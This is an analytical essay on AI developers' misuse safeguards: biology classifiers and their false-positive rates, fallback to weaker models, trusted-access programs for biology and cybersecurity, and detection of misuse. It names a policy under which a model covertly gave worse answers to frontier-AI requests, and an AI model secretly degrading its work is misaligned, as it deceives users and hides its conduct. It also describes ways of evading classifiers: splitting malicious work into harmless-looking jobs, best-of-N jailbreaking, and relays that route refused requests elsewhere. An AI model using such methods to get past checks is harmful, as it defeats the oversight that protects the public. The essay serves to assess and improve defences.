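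In over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that got this system to answer all eight target questions in full detail. Experts had found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, but only with great effort and automated tools. Getting past a classifier can also make the answers worse. On a difficult science test, two kinds of jailbreak cut Claude Opus 4's score from 74% to 49% and 32%. Since attackers may find methods that reduce answer quality less, Anthropic aims to make jailbreaking take enough time and resources that jailbreaks can be caught before anyone uses them widely. It also grades the jailbreaks it finds by severity.

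### The safety margin

Anthropic sorts biology requests into four bands: clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely harmless and clearly harmless. Its classifier is meant to block the first two bands and part of the third, and the company calls that part the safety margin. Some dangerous requests look slightly safer than they are, because the classifier misjudges them or because someone has disguised them. Blocking only the first two bands would let these requests through. The safety margin catches some of them but also blocks some honest users.

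A false positive rate depends on whether the developer counts harmless requests blocked in the margin. In August, Anthropic counted them as false positives. Its September system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block", which could exclude them, since the company blocks them on purpose. A developer could therefore report a low false positive rate while still blocking many harmless requests.

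How wide the margin should be depends on the model. Anthropic chose a wider margin for cybersecurity in Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, but still let everyone use it to look for flaws in source code.

### Fable 5 at launch

Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. By June 2026, Anthropic was no longer sure this was enough, because it worried about well-funded attackers and its models had become better at practical science. In one test, its models predicted how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. They beat AI systems built to work with proteins, despite having no special training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

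Anthropic did not yet have a classifier that could separate this kind of work from ordinary biology, and building one first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It therefore launched Fable 5 on June 9 with a filter that sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

Complaints followed at once. Reporters found that questions about mRNA vaccines, basic cancer mechanisms and mitochondria went to the weaker model, according to the news site Silicon Canals. A researcher at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling triggered the classifier in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, by typing "Hello". The tool can load information about the user's project along with the first message, which may explain the flag.

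The filter also blocked work that was mostly programming. Rob Patro maintains salmon, a widely used program that measures gene activity from RNA data, and asked Fable 5 to plan its translation into another programming language. Patro (2026) reports in *Fable is not a useful model* that Fable 5 immediately rejected the request on safety grounds and offered to send it to Opus 4.8. He had already used Opus models for several similar projects.

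The unsigned *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tested the launch version of Fable 5 in Claude Code on 120 harmless questions from a standard set of exam questions. Opus 4.8, given the same questions, answered them all.

| Subject | Questions blocked by Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
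| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

The classifier clearly wasn't distinguishing schoolwork from virus research. One of the questions it blocked was about natural selection in giraffes. The overall block rate of 36% means little because it depends on the mix of subjects, and with 15 questions in each subject, the gap between high-school biology and virology could be chance.

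Anthropic's average of under 5% of sessions with a fallback is therefore a poor measure of the experience of biology teachers and students. The filter also made the model harder to evaluate. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks and included Opus 4.8's answers in Fable 5's score. Another firm, Vals AI, published one score that included the fallback answers and another that counted each refusal as a failure.

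### The August rewrite

Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, then generated new training data and retrained the classifier. On August 7 it announced that the new version had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Users could now get Fable 5's help with lab results, symptoms and coursework, and health professionals could use it for more of their clinical work.

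Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, and that the company wanted to serve professionals in those fields through vetted access. Fable 5.1 kept the same biology safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November version still has strong biology safeguards.

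The August announcement does not give the share of dangerous requests that the classifier missed, before or after the change. Anthropic says only that it verified the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content. The announcement also omits the number of test requests and the share of harmless requests that the classifier still blocks.

The miss rate matters most because a developer can get 85% fewer fallbacks in two ways. It can teach the classifier to tell harmless requests from dangerous ones, or raise the cut-off so that more of both get through. The detailed rewrite suggests that Anthropic did the first, but either method could produce the 85% figure. Anthropic has a good reason to keep the missed requests secret, since they would show attackers what works. An overall miss rate reveals much less, and Sharma and colleagues published one for their classifier.

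### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Even a very accurate classifier blocks far more honest people than attackers, because attackers are so rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000,000 biology requests are malicious, and that the classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest (all the numbers are invented). Then

malicious requests blocked = 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

harmless requests blocked = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

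Only about one in 1,000 blocked requests is malicious. With 85% fewer false positives, the classifier blocks about 1,500 harmless requests, and about one in 150 blocked requests is malicious. That is much better for honest users, but a blocked request is still very weak evidence that the person who sent it is malicious.

The next table adds a classifier that achieves the same reduction partly by missing more.

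| Classifier | Harmless requests blocked | Malicious requests blocked | Malicious requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10,000 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Better at telling requests apart | 1,500 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Looser cut-off | 1,500 | 9.0 | 1.0 |

Users would notice no difference between the last two classifiers, but the looser one lets through ten times as many malicious requests. Lowering the catch rate from 99% to 90% raises the share of malicious requests missed from 1% to 10%.

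Whether 10,000 wrongly blocked requests are too many depends on how much damage a dangerous answer could do. If each wrong block costs an honest user $5, the original classifier costs users $50,000 to stop 10 malicious requests. That is worth it if each of those requests would have caused more than about $5,000 of damage on average. Blocking all biology instead would catch the remaining 0.1 malicious requests but also block 990,000 more harmless ones. That would be worth it only if a malicious request did about $50 million of damage on average. Someone who fears a pandemic might accept that figure, but most malicious requests would come to nothing even if the model answered them. The near-total block at launch is easier to defend as a stopgap, since Anthropic did not yet have the more precise classifier.

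### Rerouting, refusing or answering

A developer can also reduce the harm of wrongly flagging a request by sending it to a weaker model instead of refusing it. The honest user then loses only the difference in value between the two models' answers, which is close to zero for a question about mitochondria. If a weaker answer is worth 80% as much as a full one and a refusal is worth nothing, users lose as much when 10,000 harmless requests are rerouted as when 2,000 are refused.

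A fallback also gives attackers access to the weaker model, so it is only as safe as that model. The weaker model may decline a dangerous request, or its own filters may block it, but if it answers, its help has to be much less dangerous than the stronger model's. Anthropic says that Opus 5 does not match Fable 5's ability in biology, but Opus 5 scored nearly as high on the Virology Capabilities Test as Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5. The fallback may therefore provide little extra protection for questions like those on the test. It makes more sense for long research tasks if the two models differ more there, and Anthropic could make the case much stronger by publishing a comparison on such tasks. A developer should compare the two models again each time it replaces the fallback model with a better one.

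Refusal is safer when even the weaker model's answer could do serious harm, so there is good reason to keep the narrow weapons filter alongside the broad one. Refusal can also be better for automated work, because a program built for Fable 5 may produce inconsistent results if another model handles some of the steps. However, a block can stop the whole job, as the exam-question test's author warned.

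Answering every question is reasonable on topics where the model tells people little they couldn't find in a textbook, because a filter would annoy many people and prevent almost no harm. The developer can still save the exchanges and look for suspicious patterns later. But later review is a poor substitute for blocking when a single answer could give an attacker the missing step.

### Hidden restrictions on AI development

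Fable 5 also launched with a hidden restriction. Its system card said that when the model detected requests about building frontier AI systems, such as designing the infrastructure to train a large language model, it would give worse answers without telling the user. The methods included changing the user's prompt and using steering vectors, which adjust the model's internal activity to push its answers in a chosen direction. The blogger thezvi quotes the card's original wording in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

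Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. It expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Hiding such a restriction has a practical advantage, because people trying to evade a visible block can see when they have failed and need to try something else.

Researchers and developers objected within hours, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, worried for scientists who build AI systems to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

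Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours. A spokesperson apologized and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The company changed the system card on June 11, and such requests now visibly fall back to an Opus model, as requests about biology do. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers.

The critics were right about the secrecy. Some flagged requests were bound to be harmless, and a hidden restriction does the most harm to the users who made them. A biologist who sees a fallback notice can use another tool or complain, but a programmer who unknowingly gets weakened code may spend days looking for the mistake or publish results that depend on it. The developer also loses the complaints that would help it fix the classifier. Even a rate of 0.03% is 300 requests in every million. Users whose requests weren't flagged also have to wonder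 whether a poor answer was deliberate.

Making the restriction visible did not settle whether it should exist. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, had objected that Anthropic was using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same, and that this would concentrate power in the leading company. His objection also applies to a restriction users can see.

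## Giving vetted users fuller access

The safeguards on public models also block people whose job is to protect others. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many security professionals have encountered high refusal rates from the leading models. A trusted access program can relax the safeguards for such people because its operators check evidence from outside the conversation, such as a vaccine plant's business registration, biosafety officer and publications.

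The drawback of vetting is that its mistakes can be more serious than a classifier's, because someone wrongly approved may get answers for months, whereas a classifier that misses a dangerous request lets one answer through.

### One laboratory's application

In an invented example, a public vaccine laboratory in Ghana with 40 staff is working on a virus that spreads from livestock to people. It starts by listing which staff need which kind of access. The laboratory already uses the public model to write its grant reports and most of its code. Six scientists are planning how to grow the weakened vaccine strain in quantity, and two of them are also predicting which mutations would let the virus escape the vaccine. The public model blocks both tasks.

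The other 34 people should not get fuller access just because they work in the same building. If each account has a 0.5% chance of being stolen in a year, and thefts are independent, then

P(at least one stolen account) = 1 − 0.995ⁿ

where n is the number of accounts. That is 18% for 40 accounts and 3% for six.

Next, the developer verifies the director's identity and the institution. *Request access*, OpenAI's form for its biology model GPT-Rosalind, requires a government ID check and basic business information. A careful reviewer would also phone the laboratory on a number taken from an independent directory, because a fraudster can copy documents and register a similar web address. The reviewer has to use judgment if the laboratory is only two years old and has published little, since on paper it looks much like a front company. The reviewer could ask the health ministry or the foundation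 that funds the work to vouch for the laboratory.

The reviewer then assesses the work itself. Growing a weakened vaccine strain is routine for such a laboratory. The mutation work is harder to judge, because vaccine designers could use a list of escape mutations to choose which parts of the virus to target, and an attacker could use the same list to defeat the vaccine. The reviewer asks whether variants already found in nature would be enough, who would see the results, and whether the laboratory's biosafety committee has agreed. Two competent virologists could reach different decisions. In this case the reviewer allows analysis of natural variants but not the design of new ones.

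The resulting permission names the people, the task and the period. For a year, all six scientists get help with growing the strain, and for the first six months, two of them also get help with the mutation analysis. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program reportedly uses the same periods, renewing standard use yearly and approving individual high-risk projects for six months. Short terms suit risky work because projects change and staff leave. But a vaccine takes years to develop, so the laboratory would have to renew the riskier permission many times, and a slow review could interrupt an experiment. Renewal should therefore start a month or two before the current permission runs out.

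In the fourth month, one of the scientists starts asking about a different virus. There may be a new outbreak, or someone else may be using the account. The developer asks the laboratory's designated contact, who confirms the outbreak. The reviewer then amends the approval. If the contact had known nothing about it, the developer should have suspended the account that day. The mutation analysis is finished when the six months end, so the permission for it lapses even though nobody did anything wrong.

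### The biology programs

Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to approved life scientists through the Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI has several overlapping programs. The broadest, described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, lets organizations use OpenAI's ordinary models for approved work ranging from vaccine development to supervised teaching. The research must fit the institution's mission. The institution must have ways to report misconduct, controls against dishonest insiders and a named person overseeing access, and it must tell OpenAI about any suspected misuse within 24 hours.

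OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* permits more detailed answers on dual-use topics but still blocks help with weapons. It is open only to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company.

GPT-Rosalind has two tiers of access, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. The Discovery tier covers everyday work such as reading papers, analyzing data and planning experiments. The Research tier covers frontier biology and includes the strongest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. An organization approved for Discovery needs a further review before it can use the Research tier.

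OpenAI monitors the Discovery tier more strictly than the Research tier, presumably because Research users have passed a tougher review. That makes sense as protection against impostors, but reviewing an institution does little to reveal a dishonest employee, who could do more harm with the Research tier's stronger model. OpenAI should monitor Research at least as closely as Discovery.

The fourth program, OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, offers free use of GPT-Rosalind through its API for defensive projects such as disease surveillance, epidemic modeling and medical countermeasures. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* says the aim is to equip trusted public-interest institutions before a biological crisis begins. Approving laboratories beforehand is sensible because they would have little time to fill in forms during a crisis.

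### The cybersecurity programs

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three kinds of access. Defense Access is for work such as analyzing malicious software and responding to break-ins, and individuals can apply. Red Team Access is for organizations that look for weaknesses in computer systems by attacking them with the owners' permission. Specialized Access is for testing critical systems, such as power grids and the systems that transfer money between banks, and Anthropic and the US government review each application together.

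For Red Team Access, a testing firm can qualify with a recognized accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalog of software flaws. A smaller firm with neither can still qualify if it shows that it has been registered for at least a year, describes its services publicly, employs at least two certified testers, and has a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. Credit for finding a flaw is weaker evidence than it looks, because it proves only skill, which a criminal can also have. Anthropic can still refuse a firm that meets these criteria.

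Applicants for every tier must also attest that they have certain security controls. For Red Team Access, these include background checks and limits on outgoing network traffic. Attestation is quick and easy, but a careless firm may sincerely believe it meets requirements that it doesn't. Anthropic could ask a random tenth of approved firms for proof that they have the controls.

The permission covers an organization's own systems. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate approval, usually for a managed service in which its staff operate the model and give clients the finished work. OpenAI has gone further by letting approved vendors use GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions in the products they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). A small hospital can then benefit without applying to OpenAI, but the vendor has to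 notice if a customer misuses the product.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a framework that grants access based on identity and trust but still restricts harmful requests. In August 2026 the company launched GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security work, and divided its Daybreak program into two tiers. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports that Daybreak Blue covers defensive work, including finding flaws and checking repairs. Daybreak Red adds penetration testing and testing whether exploits work, and UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow* reports that only "trusted customer partners" can join. OpenAI has since developed GPT-6 Cyber, presumably for the same kinds of approved users.

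| Program | Who qualifies, and on what evidence | What it unlocks | What stays blocked | Term and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification | Vetted life-science researchers | Mythos 5.2 for biology | Anything Anthropic's usage policy bans | Reportedly a year for standard use, six months per project for high-risk use |
| Anthropic, Cyber Verification | Verified people and organizations; proof of testing work for Red Team Access and of authority to test critical systems for Specialized Access | Defensive work, attack testing or tests of critical systems, depending on the tier | Extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and other banned uses | No stated end date; Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access |
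| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organizations with a suitable research purpose; proof of identity and authority | Ordinary models for approved biology | Work outside the approved application | No stated end date; notice of suspected misuse within 24 hours |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Organizations with beneficial research, good governance and secure systems | Specialized biology models in two tiers | Access for outside users or through customer products | No stated end date; stricter monitoring for Discovery |
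| OpenAI, Rosalind Biodefense | Groups with a defensive project | Free use of GPT-Rosalind | Projects without a defensive purpose | Application by project |
| OpenAI, Daybreak | Vetted defenders for Blue; trusted partners for Red | Defensive work, plus attack testing for Red | Requests that could support real-world harm | Verification and monitoring |

When an approval has no end date, the developer has to notice if something has changed. Anthropic's cyber program would be safer if Red Team Access expired unless somebody renewed it, as approvals for high-risk biology do.

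### Stolen and shared accounts

Someone who steals an approved account gets past every identity check. Signs of theft include logins from an unfamiliar country, use around the clock, questions unrelated to the approved work, and a sudden change in writing style. The change in style may also come from a new colleague borrowing the account.

The programs try to make accounts hard to steal. SecurityBrief UK reports that individuals who use OpenAI's most permissive cyber models must turn on stronger account security. Anthropic's Defense Access currently limits API keys, the passwords that let software use a model, to seven days. A key stolen at a random moment would work for another three and a half days on average, which may still be long enough to develop an attack. From December 15, Anthropic will stop allowing these keys and require a login method that does not work on fake websites.

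Anthropic also limits Red Team Access to 75 users per organization and Specialized Access to 25. Using the same invented 0.5% risk per account, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 31% for 75 users and 12% for 25. If an organization exceeds its limit on Anthropic's developer platform, all its workspaces lose that access until it removes someone. This discourages casual sharing, but an administrator who adds one person too many can interrupt the whole team's work.

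Defense Access has no default limit, and on Anthropic's Team plan it applies to every user, including those who never do security work. Anthropic advises organizations to give access only to people who need it, but a Team customer can't follow that advice without moving to another plan. Letting Team administrators choose which users get access would fix this.

Reselling access is harder to detect because the buyer and the seller both want to hide it. A small firm that suddenly uses the model as much as a large one, on many unrelated targets, may be reselling access or may have won a big contract. The developer can ask to see the contract.

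### Insiders, drift and poor review

An insider can pass identity and employment checks because the name, job and account are all genuine. The best-known case in biology is the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at an Army laboratory, had sent them. Ivins died before any trial, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, such checks would not have stopped him.

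Colleagues are better placed than an AI company to notice that someone works alone at night, avoids questions or asks for materials the project doesn't need. OpenAI requires its biology customers to have confidential reporting channels and a person who watches for insider threats. These measures are therefore useful, provided that staff trust the channels. For the riskiest requests, a laboratory could also require a second scientist to agree before the model answers.

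Work can also drift beyond its approval without anyone intending harm. The Ghanaian laboratory might move from natural variants to variants with one extra mutation, and then to combinations that have never occurred in nature. Each change will look small if the developer compares a month's requests only with the previous month's, so it should compare them with the original application. OpenAI requires biology customers to report material changes to the information they gave it, but scientists absorbed in a project may not notice when a change becomes material.

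Reviewers can fail too, most often by judging what they understand instead of what matters. A reviewer who knows no virology can check that a university exists, but can't tell whether it needs the access it has requested. Signs of this problem are that reviewers reject applications only for missing documents, never for the science, and that they approve almost everyone from famous institutions.

A developer can test its reviewers by giving two of them the same 50 applications, including several invented ones with a hidden problem, and counting how often they disagree and how many of the problems they miss. Outside experts would help, but the people who know a field best often work for an applicant's competitors. So applicants should be able to object to a particular reviewer, and the reviewer should see only the parts of the applicant's plan that are relevant to safety.

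### Lessons from dangerous pathogens and health records

Governments have long restricted access to dangerous pathogens. In the United States, a laboratory that wants to keep certain pathogens must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture, and list the pathogens, the people who will have access and the places where the pathogens will be kept or used. The FBI screens each of those people. Registration lasts at most three years, inspectors visit the laboratory, and certain experiments need separate approval. For the most dangerous pathogens, the laboratory must also assess each person's suitability before granting access and keep assessing it afterward.

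An AI developer has neither the FBI's records nor a government inspector's legal powers, so it has to rely more on what applicants tell it. But while an inspector may spend a few days a year in a laboratory, a developer that keeps records can check every request the laboratory makes. The developer can't see what happens at the bench, so the two kinds of oversight complement each other. A developer could give more weight to a laboratory's existing government registration and focus its own effort on checking requests.

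Health research carries a different risk, that patient data will leak, so many health services keep the records on their own computers. Approved researchers log in to analyze them, and staff check the results before anyone can take them out. AI access programs mostly check who the users are and what they ask, but they could also check results before releasing them. Scientists would find the delay intolerable in an ordinary conversation, but a protein-design job that runs for a day could easily wait an hour for a colleague to review the results.

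Neither comparison shows how to make revocation work for AI. A laboratory that loses its registration has to transfer or destroy its pathogens, but a user who loses access to a model keeps every answer already received. The initial decision to grant access therefore matters more for AI, even if users can be punished later.

### Why access starts with large American organizations

The first users of these models were mostly American, and many were large organizations. OpenAI limited the April launch of GPT‑Rosalind to enterprise customers in the United States, and *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) mentioned work with Amgen, Moderna, Thermo Fisher Scientific and the Allen Institute. After the June export controls, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. A laboratory that tracks Ebola or a team that defends a poor country's tax records may need these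 models just as much.

Developers have respectable reasons to start this way. A developer with few reviewers can check a well-known company in its own country faster than an unfamiliar institute abroad, and can take the company to court if it breaks the rules. Large software companies also protect people far beyond their own country, because a fix to a widely used browser is as useful in Accra as in Boston. That argument about protecting people abroad does not cover software that only one health ministry uses. It is even weaker in biology, where a vaccine developed by a large firm may reach poor countries late or not at all.

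Applicants in some countries face a further obstacle. The earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that the applicant could be forced to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The concern about forced access is fair, because even an honest scientist can't protect an account from a government that demands the password. But refusing everyone in a country excludes the people who would respond first to an outbreak there. A developer could instead offer them narrower access for defensive tasks.

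OpenAI and Anthropic chose different starting points in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that OpenAI added tiers to a wider program in April and unlocked more for users with stronger verification, while Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a few dozen organizations. Wider access with tiers is fairer because a small team can at least start at the lowest tier, but it is riskier if that tier already includes dangerous abilities.

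### Widening access

Both companies have since widened access considerably. Anthropic now lets individual researchers and volunteer software maintainers apply for Defense Access. It has also added Glasswing members in health care, energy and communications, and plans to expand the program geographically, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*. GPT-Rosalind left preview on September 11 and is available to eligible organizations worldwide. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* also announced a workspace that OpenAI manages for qualified organizations without an enterprise account. Rosalind Biodefense accepts academic, nonprofit and government-affiliated groups from any country, according to the software company Bind.

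Some of the help is still limited to the United States. OpenAI's academic plan for GPT-Rosalind is open only to laboratories at US universities. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reports that Anthropic has promised US state, local, tribal and territorial governments up to $15 million in credits for cyber defense.

Eligibility is also worth little to an institute that can't pay. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so using 100 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens in a month costs $1,200. Free credits could cover that, but not the security controls, which may cost a small institute more than the model does.

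Anthropic publishes target waiting times of two days for Defense Access, two weeks for Red Team Access and about one week for services to customers. It says that Red Team reviews currently take longer because of high demand, and it sets no target for Specialized Access. A slow or mistaken decision does less harm because an applicant who qualifies for a lower tier gets it while waiting, and a rejected one can apply again after seven days.

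Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many organizations applied, how many it approved or how long they waited. Those figures, broken down by country and size of organization, would show why poorer countries have less access. If few institutions in those countries apply, the developer should advertise the program there. A high refusal rate would suggest that the developer asks for evidence these institutions can't supply, and if waits are long, it should add reviewers.

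Regional institutions could help with all of this. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, could vouch for the Ghanaian laboratory, which it probably knows better than a reviewer in San Francisco would. The developer would have to check a sample of its recommendations, because a regional body can be fooled or favor applicants it has ties to. A regional security team could also apply to Anthropic for approval as a managed service and then protect ten ministries that would never get through the process themselves. GPT-Rosalind is harder to share this way, because OpenAI limits it to internal work by authorized staff and forbids opening it to outside users.

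## Detecting misuse and responding to it

Some misuse gets past the filters and the vetting, so developers also have to look for it in their usage records. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published detailed accounts of operations they had stopped. These accounts are the best public evidence of how people try to misuse general-purpose AI, although the companies choose which cases to publish and outsiders can check only parts of them.

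### What the records show that one request does not

A classifier usually judges one exchange at a time, so attackers divide their work into parts that look harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes an Iranian operator who used free Claude accounts to build spying software. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but did less well when the operator split the project into ordinary-looking web-development jobs spread over several sessions.

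Sometimes no part of a conversation is suspicious. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on a network of dating apps, and at least 25,000 real people talked to them within two weeks. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for any role-play app. It was a fraud because the studio advertised the service as fully human and charged for messages, and neither fact was visible in the chats.

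Repetition can also reveal an attacker. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt and hopes that one works. If each variation had a 0.5% chance of working (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of 500 would work is about 92%. Although a single blocked request means little, 500 nearly identical ones in an afternoon are strong evidence of an attack.

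The same reasoning applies to flags in general. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of an honest user's requests and 50% of an attacker's. Over 20 requests, the attacker has a more than 99% chance of getting at least five flags, while an honest user has about a one in 700,000 chance. This calculation assumes that the flags are independent, but a virologist who asks about viruses all day may get five flags for the same innocent reason. Investigators therefore also look at evidence outside the text, such as network addresses, payment details and when the accounts were created. Anthropic linked one account that worked on poxviruses to a banned group of accounts because both used the same proxies, which are computers that hide where a user is connecting from.

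### From a blocked request to a ban

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists the steps its investigators follow, from detecting suspicious activity to sharing what they learn. In one example from May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause weeks of severe pain, spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic investigated further because the work was to take place at a military research institute.

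The investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. The platform routed their traffic through the United States and hid the content by using a service that stored no data. Its developers had also built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. An AI company that counted only blocked requests would have recorded these refusals as successes, even though the scientists may have got their answers from the competitor's model.

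Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator was back within days and soon had subscriptions under new identities. Anthropic also banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it says the Chinese company Alibaba used for distillation, but Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. A ban delays misuse and makes it more expensive, but it rarely ends a well-funded operation. The operator also learns from the ban that someone is watching. If the evidence is weak, a developer may do better to restrict the account to a less capable model and ask for proof of identity, which is also easier to undo if the user turns out to be honest.

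The next step is to repair the safeguard. After finding people who used Claude to write software for missiles and drones, Anthropic introduced classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives. A good way to test such a repair is to rerun the old case, including the parts that looked harmless, and see how early the new system would have flagged it.

Telling other developers matters because an operation may use different AI models for different parts of its work, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out. The dating-app studio had Claude run the conversations, a second company's model suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model edit the pictures, so each developer could see only its own part. Telling the authorities also matters because they can take steps that a company can't, such as seizing servers or questioning a suspect.

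Developers publish their findings last, because details of a working method help other attackers until the developer has blocked it. Anthropic published web addresses and other technical traces that defenders can use to recognize some of the operations. In the biology cases, it withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries because the scientists may be innocent. That is fair to them, but it prevents anyone outside the company from checking its account.

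### Biology work with an unclear purpose

The chikungunya project is one of five biology cases in Anthropic's September report.

| Research | What Claude did | How far the safeguards limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Later edited research documents and wrote code for the platform | Blocked the original grant requests |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Helped plan experiments, analyze data and edit text over several weeks | Kept the researcher on Anthropic's weakest models |
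| Finding out how poxviruses disable immune defenses | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| Cataloging venom toxins and optimizing them | Helped build the catalog and the design software | Hardly limited it |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research program | Helped with the designs and wrote progress reports | Hardly limited it |

All five cases have a plausible legitimate purpose. Knowing which mutations adapt bird flu to mammals could help health officials recognize a dangerous strain early. The poxvirus project aimed to weaken a virus, and the venom researcher was looking for painkillers and antidepressants, though the venom researcher's catalog also covered toxins that paralyze. The researcher in the fifth case told Claude to keep descriptions of a bacterial toxin and viral proteins vague in reports, which might have been to hide a weapons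 program or just to protect unpublished results.

Anthropic says it is not claiming that any of these scientists intended harm. It could ban them anyway because they were using Claude from places where it isn't offered, which was the stated reason in both toxin cases. This rule lets the company act without judging anyone's intentions, but it is a crude substitute for that judgment. It would not stop a scientist in a permitted country from running the same experiments, and it bars a vaccine researcher in a country where Claude isn't offered from asking about mitochondria. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

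The computer scientist John Thickstun objects to leaving these decisions to companies at all. In WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons*, an Associated Press report, he says they are making value judgments for the whole of society "without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight." The company has to make the first judgment because requests need a decision the day they arrive, but an outside body could review a sample of the bans and hear appeals.

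Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't separate good from bad in such technical work, and that only trusted access programs can offer frontier biology safely. The cases support the first claim quite well, but the second is harder to accept for scientists in excluded countries, who have no program to apply to.

### Russian and Iranian influence campaigns

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about two groups of ChatGPT accounts it had banned. The first belonged to Russian operators who wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. They appear to have run a front organization, the Social Research Center, through an invented woman named Mia Clark. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the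 center hired local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for and did much of the published research.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, and also to fake leaked documents. Here AI mostly saved office work, even though it can be very persuasive in open conversation. OpenAI also learned from the reports about activities that took place well outside its service.

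OpenAI uses the six-level Breakout Scale to describe how far a campaign spreads. In one earlier case, it assigned the lowest level to posts that stayed on a single platform and drew almost no reaction. It put another campaign in Category 2 because the campaign used several platforms but few real people shared its content. The higher levels are for claims that reach established media, prominent people and finally government policy. OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level, and Antoniuk reports that some of the operation's claims drew official denials.

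The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered articles under their names to real publications. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles. The same operators used ChatGPT to write large numbers of social media comments, but these seem to have attracted little attention. The two cases suggest that propagandists gain more from persuading an editor to accept a false story than from running many fake accounts, and OpenAI reached much the same conclusion when it compared the campaigns.

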